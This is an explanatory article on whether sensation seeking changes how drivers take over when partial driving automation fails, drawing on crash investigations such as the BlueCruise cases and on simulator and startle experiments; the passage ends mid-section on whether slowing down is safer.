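# How Personality Affects Responses to Sudden Automation Failures

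## What happens when automation fails and a person has to take over?

Many machines now do most of a task while a person supervises. Autopilots fly aircraft, control software runs chemical plants, and driver-assistance systems steer cars along motorways. An automation failure occurs when such a system stops doing its task or does it wrongly, so that the person must take over. How well people take over depends on the machine, the situation and the person, and researchers have asked whether personality makes a difference. Most of their experiments concern cars.

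On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Its driver had switched on BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers, controls speed and, on certain highways, lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. A Honda CR-V was stationary in the same lane. The car in front of the Ford swerved around the Honda, but the Ford hit it from behind, and the Honda's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no record that either the driver or the system braked or steered before the impact (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

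Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures", Skores (2026) reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a set gap to the vehicle ahead. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for a bridge is dangerous too. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. The car also had a separate emergency braking system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to react to a stationary car at night and at that speed. For the driver, this was still an automation failure, because the automation was not going to deal with the Honda and somebody had to.

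SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the driver's job at each level of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system controls either speed or steering, as adaptive cruise control does on its own. At Level 2 it controls both, and the driver must watch the road the whole time and catch whatever the system misses. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or off. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may do other things while the car drives, but must take back control when the system asks. Level 4 needs no human fallback within the conditions its makers specify, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. Level 3 is still rare, and Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) note in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that some manufacturers have recently paused it, citing weak demand, costly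 hardware and the narrow range of conditions in which it works. But drivers supervise Level 2 systems every day. Ford alone claims a billion hands-free miles, Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

The San Antonio driver did not brake, and the NTSB concluded that the navigation system had probably distracted the driver, who was relying too heavily on the automation. Distraction is a state, a passing condition like fatigue or drunkenness. Eight days after that crash, another Mach-E driver in Philadelphia hit stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and two people died. That driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. These are also states, but they might reflect a trait, meaning a lasting disposition. The obvious candidate is sensation seeking, which is roughly an appetite for intense experiences and the risks that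 come with them. A crash investigation cannot show whether a trait was responsible, because almost anyone can look away for a few seconds, and a habitual risk-taker may happen to be watching the road when the automation fails. To find out whether a trait matters, researchers have to measure it, put many people through the same failure and compare what they do.

### From noticing to regaining control

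When automation fails, the person taking over has to *notice* that something is wrong, *diagnose* it, *choose* a response, *act*, and then *stabilise* the system. These steps can overlap. For example, drivers often put their hands on the wheel before they understand why they need to.

Researchers measure each step differently. For noticing, they track the eyes and time the first glance back to the road, or count the people who never react. For diagnosis, they may stop the simulation and ask where the other cars are, or have participants rate their own grasp of the situation afterwards. For choice, they record whether the driver braked, swerved, did both or did neither. Action is the easiest to time. Takeover time runs from the system's request, or from the failure if there was no request, to the person's first deliberate control input. For stabilising, they assess the quality of the driving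 that follows. In *Human Automation Coordination*, a simulator study of takeovers, Hopkins (2019) measured how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel and how soon they took over, and then how much the steering varied, how hard the car accelerated and how long it spent out of its lane. Stabilising can continue well after the danger has passed. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they were watching the road as much as in normal manual driving.

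A takeover time means little without the time budget, which is the time between the first available sign of a failure and the harm it will cause if nobody acts. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and a stationary car is 150 m ahead when the first sign of trouble appears. The time budget is 150 ÷ 27.8, or about 5.4 seconds. The driver cannot use all of it, because hard braking (say 7 m/s²) takes another 55 m, so the brakes have to go on within about 3.4 seconds. A driver who responds in 3 seconds travels 83 m before braking and stops with a little over 11 m to spare. A driver who needs 7 seconds would travel 194 m in that time, and so hits the stationary car before braking.

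Suppose instead that the automation stops steering. The car is 0.9 m from the edge of its lane and drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s, so it reaches the edge in 3 seconds. The response that was quick enough for the stationary car comes just as the car reaches the edge, with no time left to steer back. After 7 seconds, the car is 1.2 m past the edge.

A fast response can also be a poor one. A driver who grabs the wheel at the sound of an alarm and swerves without checking the next lane has a short takeover time. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports a less obvious case. In one of its two simulator experiments, 27 people sat in a real Jaguar surrounded by projected scenery and drove four short routes, each with a different amount of automation. At one point the car in front braked to a standstill in two seconds. People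 using adaptive cruise control braked after 1.29 seconds on average, compared with 1.53 seconds for people driving entirely by hand. Yet all five collisions happened with adaptive cruise control, which had been following at 23 m, while the manual drivers had left an average of 40 m.

The same experiment shows why a slow response may be sensible. Drivers who had more room left braked later, with a correlation of 0.71 in manual driving and 0.93 when the car steered but the driver controlled the speed (1 would be a perfect relation). Six drivers in those two conditions never braked and came to no harm because they were more than 80 m back. So if one personality group braked half a second later than another, that alone would not show that it drove worse.

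### Announced and silent failures

In an announced failure, the system issues a takeover request, a signal for the person to resume control. In a silent failure it gives no warning, often because it cannot detect what has gone wrong. A car cannot warn its driver about an obstacle that its sensors have missed, for example. Silent failures are a current regulatory problem. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) also describes a US investigation, separate from the one in its title, that covers 3.2 million Teslas. It began with crashes in fog and similar conditions, where the software had not warned drivers that they needed to take over.

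A warning does not guarantee that the driver will take over, either. While Ford was developing BlueCruise, some drivers stopped paying attention to the road or failed to respond to warnings to retake control, according to confidential Ford documents from 2018–19 reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. Ford says it improved the displays and alerts before the launch.

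People may get warning of a failure from their surroundings as well as from the machine. Hopkins compared failures that drivers could see coming from cues outside the car with failures that had no such cue. Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and understood the situation better when they had outside cues. A takeover request six seconds before the failure also helped, compared with no display.

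The other experiment by de Winter and colleagues shows how much an outside cue can matter. Twenty-four people each made four drives through a simulated town shown on three monitors. In each drive, a pedestrian (or, in one drive, a Dalmatian) walked into the road, and any automation running at the time switched off without warning. One of the 96 encounters ended in a collision, during a drive where the automation steered only at junctions, so the person was in full control when the pedestrian stepped out.

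The failures at red lights went very differently. The car correctly slowed by itself as it approached the junction. Then, at 11 km/h and between 12 and 20 m short of the junction, the automation switched off and the car rolled on. The only cues were a change in the engine sound and the car not quite stopping. At that speed the driver had about 4 to 6.5 seconds before reaching the junction, which should be plenty, since people in the Jaguar braked for a sudden stop sign in about one second. But 10 of the 24 drivers ran at least one red light when the car was automated only around junctions, and 8 of the 24 did so when it was automated throughout. Four ran a light when driving by hand, though that count covers the whole route rather than two chosen junctions.

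These drivers were probably unusually ready to take over, because they knew the automation could fail and a situation required them to intervene about once every three minutes. De Winter and colleagues contrast the drivers' one-second reactions to the stop sign with the 3.5 seconds that drivers needed in an earlier study of an unexpected failure. Most participants were students, and the team notes that young people tend to score higher on sensation seeking, so the results may not hold for drivers in general.

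Drivers at a red light either stop or do not. Steering failures come in every degree of urgency, and Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, used that to find out how people adjust. Twenty people watched an automated car go round a bend at about 18 mph in a simulator. Partway through each 15-second trial the steering developed an error, anywhere from trivial to severe, and no alarm sounded. Participants pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The team described each of 28 failures by the time the car would need to reach the edge of the road if nobody acted, which is the time budget, and then worked out how much of it was left at the moment of takeover. On average:

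time left = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time budget

When people had 2.2 seconds to respond, they took over after about 1.1 seconds, with 1.1 seconds left. When they had 4.7 seconds, they took over after 2.7, with 2.0 left. Each extra second available made the response 0.64 seconds slower but increased the safety margin by 0.36 seconds, so the slower responses were safer. One explanation is that people add up the visible error over time and act when the total is large enough, which takes longer when the error is small. Listening for target letters at the same time cut the margin by about 0.1 seconds and made the first steering correction about 12% weaker.

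In Mole and colleagues' results, about 61% of the predicted variation came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35% came from differences between people. Personality can help explain only the differences between people, which also reflect skill, experience and every other stable characteristic. The sample was small, and the team treats the percentages as approximate, but personality can explain only a limited share of the variation in response timing in a task like this one.

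Participants left the road in only nine trials (0.25%), but they expected a failure every time and had no traffic and little besides the road to look at. When the study's model included an extra one-second delay, roughly how much surprise slows a driver according to earlier research, the car left its lane in more than 75% of failures on typical rural and motorway bends.

### Losing track while supervising

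A driver who is steering knows roughly where the other cars are, because steering requires looking. Once the car steers itself, the driver can stop looking, and their picture of what is going on (their situation awareness) tends to fade.

People also have trouble taking over from failed automation outside driving. A meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared more automation with less, in settings such as process control and aviation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved (an average rank correlation of +0.51), but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Their situation awareness also declined (−0.29). The trade-off was sharpest in experiments where the automation went from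 informing people to choosing the action for them, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after the return to manual control.

The second pair of figures rests on at most six experiments, because only nine of the 18 measured the return to manual control and three of those found no effect. The analysis used ranks, so it shows the direction and consistency of the trade-off but not its size in seconds or errors. Still, a Level 2 car is clearly on the bad side of the line, since it chooses and carries out both the speed and the steering.

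It is reasonable to check a reliable system less often. If a system fails once a year, checking it every second wastes attention. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and people sometimes recognise it in themselves. After a drive of about six minutes, 17 of the 27 drivers in the Jaguar told de Winter and colleagues that full automation had made them complacent or distracted.

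BlueCruise has a safeguard against this, a camera that tracks the driver's gaze and triggers an alert after five seconds of looking away. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels 167 m in that time. A brief glance at the road also reset the timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. The NTSB found repeated glances away from the road, with very little looking ahead in between.

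Some people stay attentive while automation is driving. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself through traffic jams at Level 3 but was controlled by a hidden driver. The assessors were allowed to take their eyes off the road, but they mostly kept watching it, anticipated trouble and stayed ready to intervene. Their vigilance may owe more to training and circumstance than to temperament, because they were experts on a short ride who had to describe their thoughts aloud, which is enough to keep most people alert.

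## What is sensation seeking, and why might it matter when automation fails?

The American psychologist Marvin Zuckerman, who developed the first questionnaires for sensation seeking, defined it as the trait of wanting varied, new and intense experiences and accepting risks to have them. The risks in his definition can be physical, social, legal or financial, so it covers the person who drives too fast as well as the person who bets too much. He divided the trait into four components:

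- *Thrill and adventure seeking* is an attraction to speed and physical danger.
- *Experience seeking* is a liking for novelty and unconventional ways of living.
- *Disinhibition* is a readiness to ignore social restraints, for example by drinking heavily or gambling.
- *Boredom susceptibility* is a dislike of routine and of predictable people and events.

*Sensation seeking* (2018), a book chapter, describes Zuckerman's early proposal that people who score high on the trait may be chronically underaroused and need extra stimulation to reach their best level of arousal. Watching a reliable machine provides very little stimulation, which is one reason to think the trait might matter for people who supervise automation.

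### Measuring the trait

Form V of Zuckerman's Sensation Seeking Scale has 40 pairs of statements, ten for each component. People pick the statement in each pair that fits them better. One pair is about whether they would like to try a parachute jump. Each sensation-seeking answer adds one point to the total, which can range from 0 to 40.

Jeffrey Arnett, another psychologist, published an alternative inventory in 1994. It has 20 statements about novelty and intensity (liking loud music, for example), and people use a four-point scale to rate how well each one describes them. The Brief Sensation Seeking Scale has eight statements, two for each of Zuckerman's components, including one about wanting to try bungee jumping.

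High scores on different questionnaires do not mean the same thing. Zuckerman's scale includes items about getting drunk or high, and Arnett's inventory does not, so a mountaineer who doesn't drink would lose points only on Zuckerman's. People can also reach the same total through different components. Two people can both score 20 out of 40, one by choosing every thrill-seeking and experience-seeking answer and the other by choosing every disinhibited and easily bored one. There is little reason to expect them to supervise a machine in the same way.

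Sensation seeking also overlaps with extraversion in some analyses and with disinhibition in others, depending on the questionnaire. In *Personality correlates of startle habituation*, LaRowe, Patrick and colleagues (2006) gave students Zuckerman's scale along with several others. Among these students, high total scores on Zuckerman's scale were much more closely related to weak self-restraint (a correlation of −0.68 with a measure of self-restraint) than to extraversion (0.29).

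Some components are also harder to measure than others. Researchers measure how consistent the answers within a component are, using a coefficient that normally runs from 0 to 1. *Sensation Seeking, Non-contextual Decision Making, and Driving Abilities* (Gianfranchi, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2017) lists values of about 0.8 for thrill and adventure seeking, but only 0.53 to 0.65 for boredom susceptibility. Noisy measurement makes a real correlation look smaller than it is, which is a problem here because boredom susceptibility is probably the component that matters most when someone is monitoring a machine.

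### Risky driving

Sensation seekers take more risks when they drive manually. Gianfranchi and colleagues summarise a 1997 review by Jonah, in which he found at least 40 studies on the question. Most linked higher sensation-seeking scores to speeding, drunk driving, running red lights or a low opinion of seat belts. Higher scorers also had a greater risk of collisions. Thrill and adventure seeking was most closely linked to risky driving, followed by disinhibition and boredom susceptibility.

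Jonah estimated that sensation seeking might account for about 10–15% of the variation in risky driving, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.32 to 0.39. That is a useful amount for a single personality trait, but at least 85% of the variation would come from other things.

Much of this research relied on drivers' own reports of what they did. In 2019, Louw, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues measured speed directly in *The Relationship Between Sensation Seeking and Speed Choice in Road Environments*. Thirty-five people drove along simulated town and country roads, with instructions to drive as if they were in a hurry. Their scores on Arnett's inventory correlated 0.63 with the speed they stayed below 95% of the time. The correlation was above 0.8 in the two youngest age groups, though these had only 8 and 12 people. There was no overall correlation among drivers over 40.

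Two findings from this experiment matter for automation failures. The link between sensation seeking and speed weakened as the road became more hazardous, for example where pedestrians might step out. Sensation seeking also predicted how fast people chose to drive but no other measure of how they controlled the car, such as how well they kept it in its lane.

Gianfranchi and colleagues came closer to testing sudden events. They had 131 students, with an average age of about 20, ride a Honda moped simulator through five courses containing 39 hazardous scenes, then used 18 measures of speed, braking, steadiness and accidents to sort them into prudent, imprudent and insecure groups. The imprudent group did not stand out on any component of sensation seeking, although it should have scored highest if sensation seeking made people ride badly. Among the men, prudent riders scored higher on thrill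 and adventure seeking than insecure riders (7.9 out of 10 compared with 4.6).

The students also played a card game in which some decks lose money in the long run and players have to learn to avoid them. Thrill seekers who played badly had about 14 accidents on the moped, compared with about 10 for those who played well. So thrill seeking was associated with more accidents only in people who also made poor decisions. The team did not time reactions to individual hazards, so the accident counts cannot show whether these riders reacted badly to the hazards or reached them too fast.

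People choose to speed, drive drunk or run red lights, but they do not choose an automation failure, and a taste for risk does not obviously change how quickly they brake when one happens. Their earlier choices, however, can leave them less time to brake. If a stationary car is 150 m ahead, a driver travelling at 100 km/h has about 3.4 seconds to start braking, while a driver travelling at 120 km/h has about 2.1 seconds. A sensation seeker who sets the cruise control 20 km/h higher could therefore crash more often, even with the same reactions as everyone else. Experiments that fix the speed for all participants remove this effect.

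Sensation seeking might also change how people handle the failure itself, by affecting their attention beforehand, their reaction when it happens, or the manoeuvre they choose afterwards.

### Before the failure: boredom

High sensation seekers tend to be good at dividing their attention but worse at keeping it on one thing, and repetition bores them quickly. Supervising automation is repetitive and requires sustained attention. A bored supervisor might pick up a phone, start a conversation or daydream, and so notice a failure late. Louw and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study that fits this account, in which high sensation seekers were more likely to take on a demanding second task when adaptive cruise control was running.

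On this account, high scorers should look at the road less and take longer to take over than low scorers. The difference should be largest in silent failures, because an alarm brings a driver's attention back to the task, and it should grow with the length of the uneventful period before the failure. Most takeover experiments give drivers little time to get bored. In the simulator studies by Mole and colleagues and de Winter and colleagues, for example, people had to step in every few minutes or more often. A study with that sort of schedule could easily miss an effect that would appear after an hour on an empty motorway.

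Sensation seekers may also worry less about the automation. Volosin, Kálnay and colleagues (2024), in *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 328 Hungarian-speaking adults and found that people with lower sensation-seeking scores were more concerned about autonomous vehicles. Drivers who worry less might check the automation less often, but the survey was about opinions of fully automated cars, and none of the respondents had to supervise one. Volosin and colleagues also mention an argument that sensation seekers would rather drive themselves because it is more exciting. In that case, some of the most easily bored drivers would leave the automation off and never face its failures.

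### At the failure: startle and novelty

A sudden loud noise makes people blink and tense up before they can think. Startle is a recognised concern among airline pilots, and it might also disrupt a driver's response to an alarm or a sudden swerve. If sensation seekers startle less, they might respond faster or more calmly. Researchers can test whether they startle less by playing bursts of noise and recording the activity of the muscle that closes the eye.

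Lissek and Powers (2003), in *Sensation seeking and startle modulation by physically threatening images*, screened 193 students and picked 16 who scored high on sensation seeking and 16 who scored low, paying particular attention to thrill and adventure seeking. When they first played noise on its own, the quietest burst that made people blink was about 78 decibels for the high scorers and 79 for the low scorers, and the groups blinked about equally hard at 100 decibels.

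The groups differed only when the noise came with a threatening picture, such as a pointed gun or a hostile animal. On average, low scorers blinked about 27% more strongly during threatening pictures than during neutral ones, such as household appliances. High scorers blinked about 7% more strongly, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The overall pattern was statistically clear, but the direct comparison of the two groups' reactions to threat narrowly missed the strict threshold Lissek and Powers set. When asked afterwards, the groups reported similar amounts of fear.

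LaRowe and colleagues also found no link between sensation seeking and the basic startle reflex. In two sessions a week apart, 48 students heard 24 bursts of noise while looking at plain geometric shapes. Their sensation-seeking scores were almost unrelated to the strength of their initial startle (a correlation of 0.13). High scorers got used to the noise faster, but this link weakened after adjusting for gender and initial startle, and was no longer reliable after also adjusting for extraversion. Samples of this size could miss a small difference, but neither experiment supports the idea that sensation seekers are harder to startle.

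High and low sensation seekers seem to differ in how much fear adds to the reflex. In 2005, Lissek, Baas and colleagues tested this in *Sensation Seeking and the Aversive Motivational System*, using real unpleasant events instead of pictures. They split 34 healthy volunteers at the middle score into two groups of 17. The "high" group averaged 26 out of 40, at the 76th percentile of Zuckerman's reference sample, and the "low" group averaged 15, at the 7th percentile. The experiment therefore compared moderately high scorers with very low ones.

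The volunteers sat through a series of two-minute periods and could see on a screen what to expect in each. In safe periods, nothing unpleasant happened. In predictable periods, a loud noise (a smoke alarm, a scream, a high tone or a hiss) could come only when a coloured shape was on the screen. In unpredictable periods, it could come at any time. Meanwhile, the team triggered the startle reflex with short bursts of noise or puffs of air to the forehead to measure how much the threat strengthened it.

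When the coloured shape appeared, both groups startled more, but the increase was much larger in low scorers (1.90 standard deviations) than in high scorers (0.66). Across all 34 people, sensation seeking correlated negatively with the increase (−0.48). This correlation held after the team adjusted for the larger number of men in the high-scoring group.

The results for unpredictable threat were less clear. Low scorers startled more than in the safe periods, and high scorers showed no reliable change. But the difference between the groups was not reliable, and the correlation with sensation seeking disappeared once the team allowed for gender. Low scorers did, however, show a stronger sweating response than high scorers as an unpredictable period began. Lissek and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to read much into the missing effects. The two groups rated the unpleasant noises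 as about equally intense, at 7.1 and 7.0 out of 10.

People high and low in sensation seeking differed most clearly in how they reacted to a warning that something bad might be coming. A takeover request is such a warning, so sensation seekers might stay calmer after one. A silent failure gives no warning, and the laboratory evidence for a difference without one is much weaker. The startle blink peaks within about 0.12 seconds, while a takeover lasts several seconds. If startle matters in a failure, it is probably because of the fear and confusion that follow, and neither of Lissek's experiments measured what people did next. The two experiments involved only 66 people in total and share a lead researcher.

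People who score low on sensation seeking react more strongly to a warning, which might prepare them to act. If so, high scorers' calm would make them slower to respond.

Sensation seekers' interest in novelty could also help them. They tend to turn their attention more strongly towards new things of moderate intensity, particularly things that interest them, whereas low scorers are more likely to show a defensive reaction in which the heart speeds up. *Differences in Pre-Attentive Processes of Sound Intensity Change* reports that high scorers also had a larger brain response when a sound became quieter, but the two groups did not differ reliably when it became louder. The brain produces this response whether or not the person is attending to the sound.

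That could conceivably matter in a silent failure like the one near de Winter and colleagues' red lights, where the engine sound changed, because a person who picks up a fading sound more readily might notice such a failure sooner. But an automatic brain response is very different from pressing the brake.

### After the failure: risk tolerance

Research on manual driving is more relevant to how people choose what to do once they understand what has happened. In *The interplay of personality traits with drivers’ gap acceptance*, Hensch, Beggiato and colleagues showed 121 people videos of an intersection with traffic approaching from the left. Those who scored higher on sensation seeking accepted smaller time gaps when deciding to turn. A driver whose automation has just failed may face a similar choice between braking behind an obstacle and pulling into a gap in the next lane.

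If the same tolerance of risk applies, high scorers should swerve into smaller gaps, brake later or less hard, and finish with less room to spare. They could take over as quickly as other drivers and differ only in how they manoeuvre. The bolder choice would not always be worse, because swerving can avoid a crash when there is no longer room to stop, though it can also cause one when there is a car in the next lane.

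There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in an automation failure than in the intersection videos. People watching a video can judge a gap in safety, whereas a driver in a failure may have only a second or two to respond and no good options. Louw and colleagues also found that high and low scorers behaved more alike as the road became riskier, and a failure on a busy motorway is at the risky end of that range.

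Jonah offered two explanations for sensation seekers' risky driving. They may overrate their skill and so fail to see the danger, or they may see it and accept it for the thrill. A driver who underestimates the danger might also brake late when automation fails, but one who speeds for the thrill has no such reason to brake late, because crashing is not the thrill they seek.

### Why the effects could cancel out

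Boredom should make sensation seekers slower to take over. Calmness or an interest in novelty could make them faster, and risk tolerance could change what they do without changing when they start. Boredom would have the largest effect on a long, dull drive that ends in a failure without warning. Any advantage at the moment of failure would be easier to see in a short session where everyone is watching the road, because there would be almost no boredom to offset it.

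Opposite effects could cancel out even within one experiment. Suppose low scorers always take over in 2.0 seconds. High scorers take over in 1.7 seconds when they are watching the road, but in 2.9 seconds when they are distracted, which happens in one failure out of four. Their average is (3 × 1.7 + 2.9) ÷ 4 = 2.0 seconds, the same as the low scorers'. But if a driver has to take over within 2.5 seconds to avoid a crash, high scorers crash in a quarter of failures and low scorers in none.

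These numbers are invented, and an average difference near zero may also mean that the trait has no effect. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to record where people were looking when the failure began, and separately measure how long they took to notice it and how long they then took to act.

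## Have sensation seekers been found to respond differently?

Three experiments have measured people's sensation seeking and recorded what they did in a car that was partly driving itself or that suddenly behaved strangely. High scorers differed from low scorers in all three. The differences were in their attention before anything went wrong, their behavior in the first two seconds after a strange event, and how soon they switched off a system that was working. No experiment seems to have shown that sensation seekers take over from failed automation faster or more slowly than other people.

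### Attention while the automation works

Of the three experiments, only Rudin-Brown and Parker's, published in 2004, included a failure of driving automation. The drivers were in a real car on a test track, although Louw and colleagues call it a simulator study. Eighteen experienced drivers followed another vehicle under three conditions. In one, they had no adaptive cruise control and kept an average gap of 2 seconds themselves. In the other two, the cruise control kept the gap at either 1.4 or 2.4 seconds. At 100 km/h, those gaps would be about 56, 39 and 67 m. The order of the conditions varied between drivers.

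The drivers also had a secondary task of locating items and a test of how quickly they detected hazards. With cruise control on, they located more items per minute but took longer to respond to hazards. The system had relieved them of part of the driving, and they seem to have used the spare attention for the secondary task. This pattern was particularly strong in high sensation seekers. Drivers' lane position also varied more with cruise control on, and this change was again larger in high sensation seekers. Adaptive cruise control does not steer, so the drivers were steering less steadily.

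In Louw and colleagues' simulator, sensation seeking was not linked to how well people kept their lane when driving by hand. Perhaps high scorers steer as well as anyone until automation gives them a chance to do something else. That would fit the boredom account, although it means comparing two small experiments with different roads and tasks. In the track experiment, the researchers also gave drivers a distraction, whereas a bored driver on a motorway has to decide to pick up the phone. Sensation seekers might differ from other people more in that decision than in how they divide their attention afterwards.

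During the drive with the 2.4-second gap, Rudin-Brown and Parker simulated a failure of the cruise control. Late intervention was associated with locus of control rather than sensation seeking, although high sensation seekers had been slower to detect hazards. Drivers who believed that outcomes depend mainly on outside forces (an external locus of control) took longer to intervene than those who believed that outcomes depend mainly on their own actions (an internal locus). Externals may have waited longer for the system to recover because they felt that events were beyond their control, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

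Sensation seeking may still affect how fast people intervene, because with 18 drivers and a single simulated failure, only a strong link would be distinguishable from chance. Drivers may also feel a cruise-control failure through the car's movement, so someone absorbed in another task could notice it without looking up. The locus-of-control result comes from the same 18 people and needs repeating just as much.

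The drivers' trust in the cruise control rose after they had used it, and the failure did not lower it. All of them said that they relied on the system to keep a safe distance. Kazi, Stanton and colleagues suggest in *Designer Driving* that the drivers may not have understood the system. They were used to ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed but ignores the car in front, and people who do not know what a system is supposed to do will have trouble noticing when it fails.

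Kazi and colleagues also object that a one-off test cannot show how trust changes with experience. In their own experiment, 15 students drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control for five minutes a day over ten days. The system always worked for one group, failed on half the days for another and failed every day for the rest. When it failed, it suddenly accelerated once the car passed 50 mph. The group with the reliable system trusted it more from the fifth day onwards than in the first four. The group whose system failed every day reported moderate trust throughout.

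These groups were tiny and the experiment was about trust, not personality. Still, if trust takes several days to settle, attention might too. Adaptive cruise control is new to drivers on a first drive, and sensation seekers like novelty. A single session can't show whether the gap Rudin-Brown and Parker found between high and low scorers would be larger after a month of commuting or disappear once everyone is equally bored.

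### The first seconds after a strange event

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks*, studied what happens after a surprise. They put 32 people aged 18 to 26 in a full-size Ford Fusion surrounded by six screens. The participants drove it by hand around a rural loop with a 35 mph limit. After a practice drive and an uneventful one, each person made three more drives, and towards the end of each the car behaved as if someone had hacked it:

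- A siren sounded, although there was no emergency vehicle in sight.
- The car beeped and two warning signs kept lighting up on the dashboard.
- The experimenter took control of the car and made it weave between lanes.

Only the weaving car is much like an automation failure, but the driver had been steering until that moment and so hadn't had a long period of supervision in which to get bored. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how sensation seekers behave when they supervise automation, but a reasonable way to look for differences in how they react to a surprise.

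Zhang and colleagues measured three outcomes: the difference between the car's speed after the event and its speed in the five seconds before, its average acceleration over the first two seconds after the event, and the time until the driver first reacted. They timed the reaction from video, and it could be as small as putting a second hand on the wheel or glancing at a mirror. After the drives, participants filled in the Brief Sensation Seeking Scale and the Driver Behavior Questionnaire, which asks about errors, lapses and deliberate violations of driving rules. Half had received training beforehand on vehicle cyberattacks and how to respond to them.

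The table shows which characteristics predicted each outcome. A minus sign means more slowing or a quicker reaction.

| | Change in speed | Acceleration in the first 2 seconds | Time to first reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition (per point) | no reliable link | −0.24 | no reliable link |
| Boredom susceptibility | no reliable link | linked when tested alone, then left out | no reliable link |
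| Thrill seeking and experience seeking | no reliable link | no reliable link | no reliable link |
| Driving violations (per point) | +1.34 | +0.30 | no reliable link |
| Training | −1.59 | no reliable link | −8.93 seconds |

Drivers with higher disinhibition scores slowed more, or sped up less, in the first two seconds (b = −0.24, p < 0.001). One might expect the opposite from research on risky driving. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sensation seekers explore their surroundings more as they drive, so they are more likely to notice what is happening and respond to it.

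Their other two measures do not support that explanation. Drivers who noticed more should have reacted sooner, because the list of first reactions included looking at the dashboard and checking the mirrors. But no part of sensation seeking predicted when people reacted or how much their speed changed. This combination of results could occur if drivers briefly lifted a foot off the accelerator and then carried on as before. It could also occur if they happened to be slowing already, because the acceleration measure, unlike the speed measure, is not adjusted for what the car was doing before the event.

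The result for driving violations is also awkward. The violations score records how often people ignore the rules of the road, so one would expect it to rise with disinhibition, yet the two scores were related to drivers' responses in opposite directions. Someone who scored one point above average on both would be expected to differ from the average driver by only 0.30 − 0.24 = +0.06. The disinhibition result compares drivers of the same gender who report similar numbers of violations and face the same event. If disinhibited people outside the laboratory also break more traffic rules, they might not slow down any more than other drivers do.

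### How solid is the disinhibition result?

Zhang and colleagues first tested each characteristic separately against each outcome and kept those that passed the 5% threshold. Sensation seeking had four components and there were three outcomes, which made 12 tests. If the trait had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The p-value for the disinhibition result was far below 5%, so if that p-value is right, screening alone is not a convincing explanation for the result.

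The p-values published by Zhang and colleagues are probably too small. Each of the 32 drivers made three drives with an event and so supplied up to three observations. A driver's disinhibition score is the same in all three, and a cautious driver is likely to be cautious each time, so three drives by one person provide less information than one drive each by three people. Zhang and colleagues describe an ordinary linear regression and mention no adjustment for this, so their p-values are what one would get from about 90 independent observations.

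The likely damage can be estimated. If *r* is the correlation between the same person's responses on different drives, after allowing for everything else in the model, the uncertainty around a lasting characteristic such as disinhibition should be larger by a factor of about

√(1 + 2*r*)

The published coefficient for disinhibition is 3.9 times its standard error. With 32 people, this ratio has to exceed roughly 2.05 to pass the 5% threshold. If *r* is 0.35, the ratio falls to about 3.0. In the worst case, where each person responds identically every time (*r* = 1), it falls to about 2.2, giving a p-value of about 0.03. So the result might still be significant after the correction, but a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when it is the lowest of 12.

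The training result looks more useful in practice but is more fragile. Trained drivers reacted about nine seconds sooner, with a published ratio of 2.3, which would drop below the threshold if *r* were more than about 0.14. When the car was weaving, only pulling over counted as a reaction, which helps explain why reactions on that drive came 16 to 19 seconds later than on the other two. Trained drivers had learned how to respond to an attack, so they may have pulled over sooner without noticing anything sooner.

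The disinhibition result is also in doubt because the score rests on two questions that people answered after the drives, when how they had just behaved could have influenced their answers. Women had higher average disinhibition scores than men (3.6 compared with 3.0) and also slowed more. The model is meant to separate the effects of gender and disinhibition, but the sample included only seven women.

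All drivers also went through the events in the same order, so they had already experienced two odd events when the car began to weave. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their sample was small and local and none of their outcomes was critical to safety. Their model has only one disinhibition coefficient for all three events, so it cannot show whether disinhibited drivers slowed down when the car was weaving, where slowing would help, or when they heard an irrelevant siren.

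### Is slowing down the safer response?

Zhang and colleagues describe the disinhibited drivers' response as potentially safer, but whether it is depends on the event. Slowing down helps when the car is weaving because it gives the driver more time to correct the steering or stop. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), a car pointing 2 degrees off course drifts sideways at about 0.55 m/s and moves 0.9 m in 1.6 seconds. At 25 mph, it takes 2.3 seconds to drift that far.

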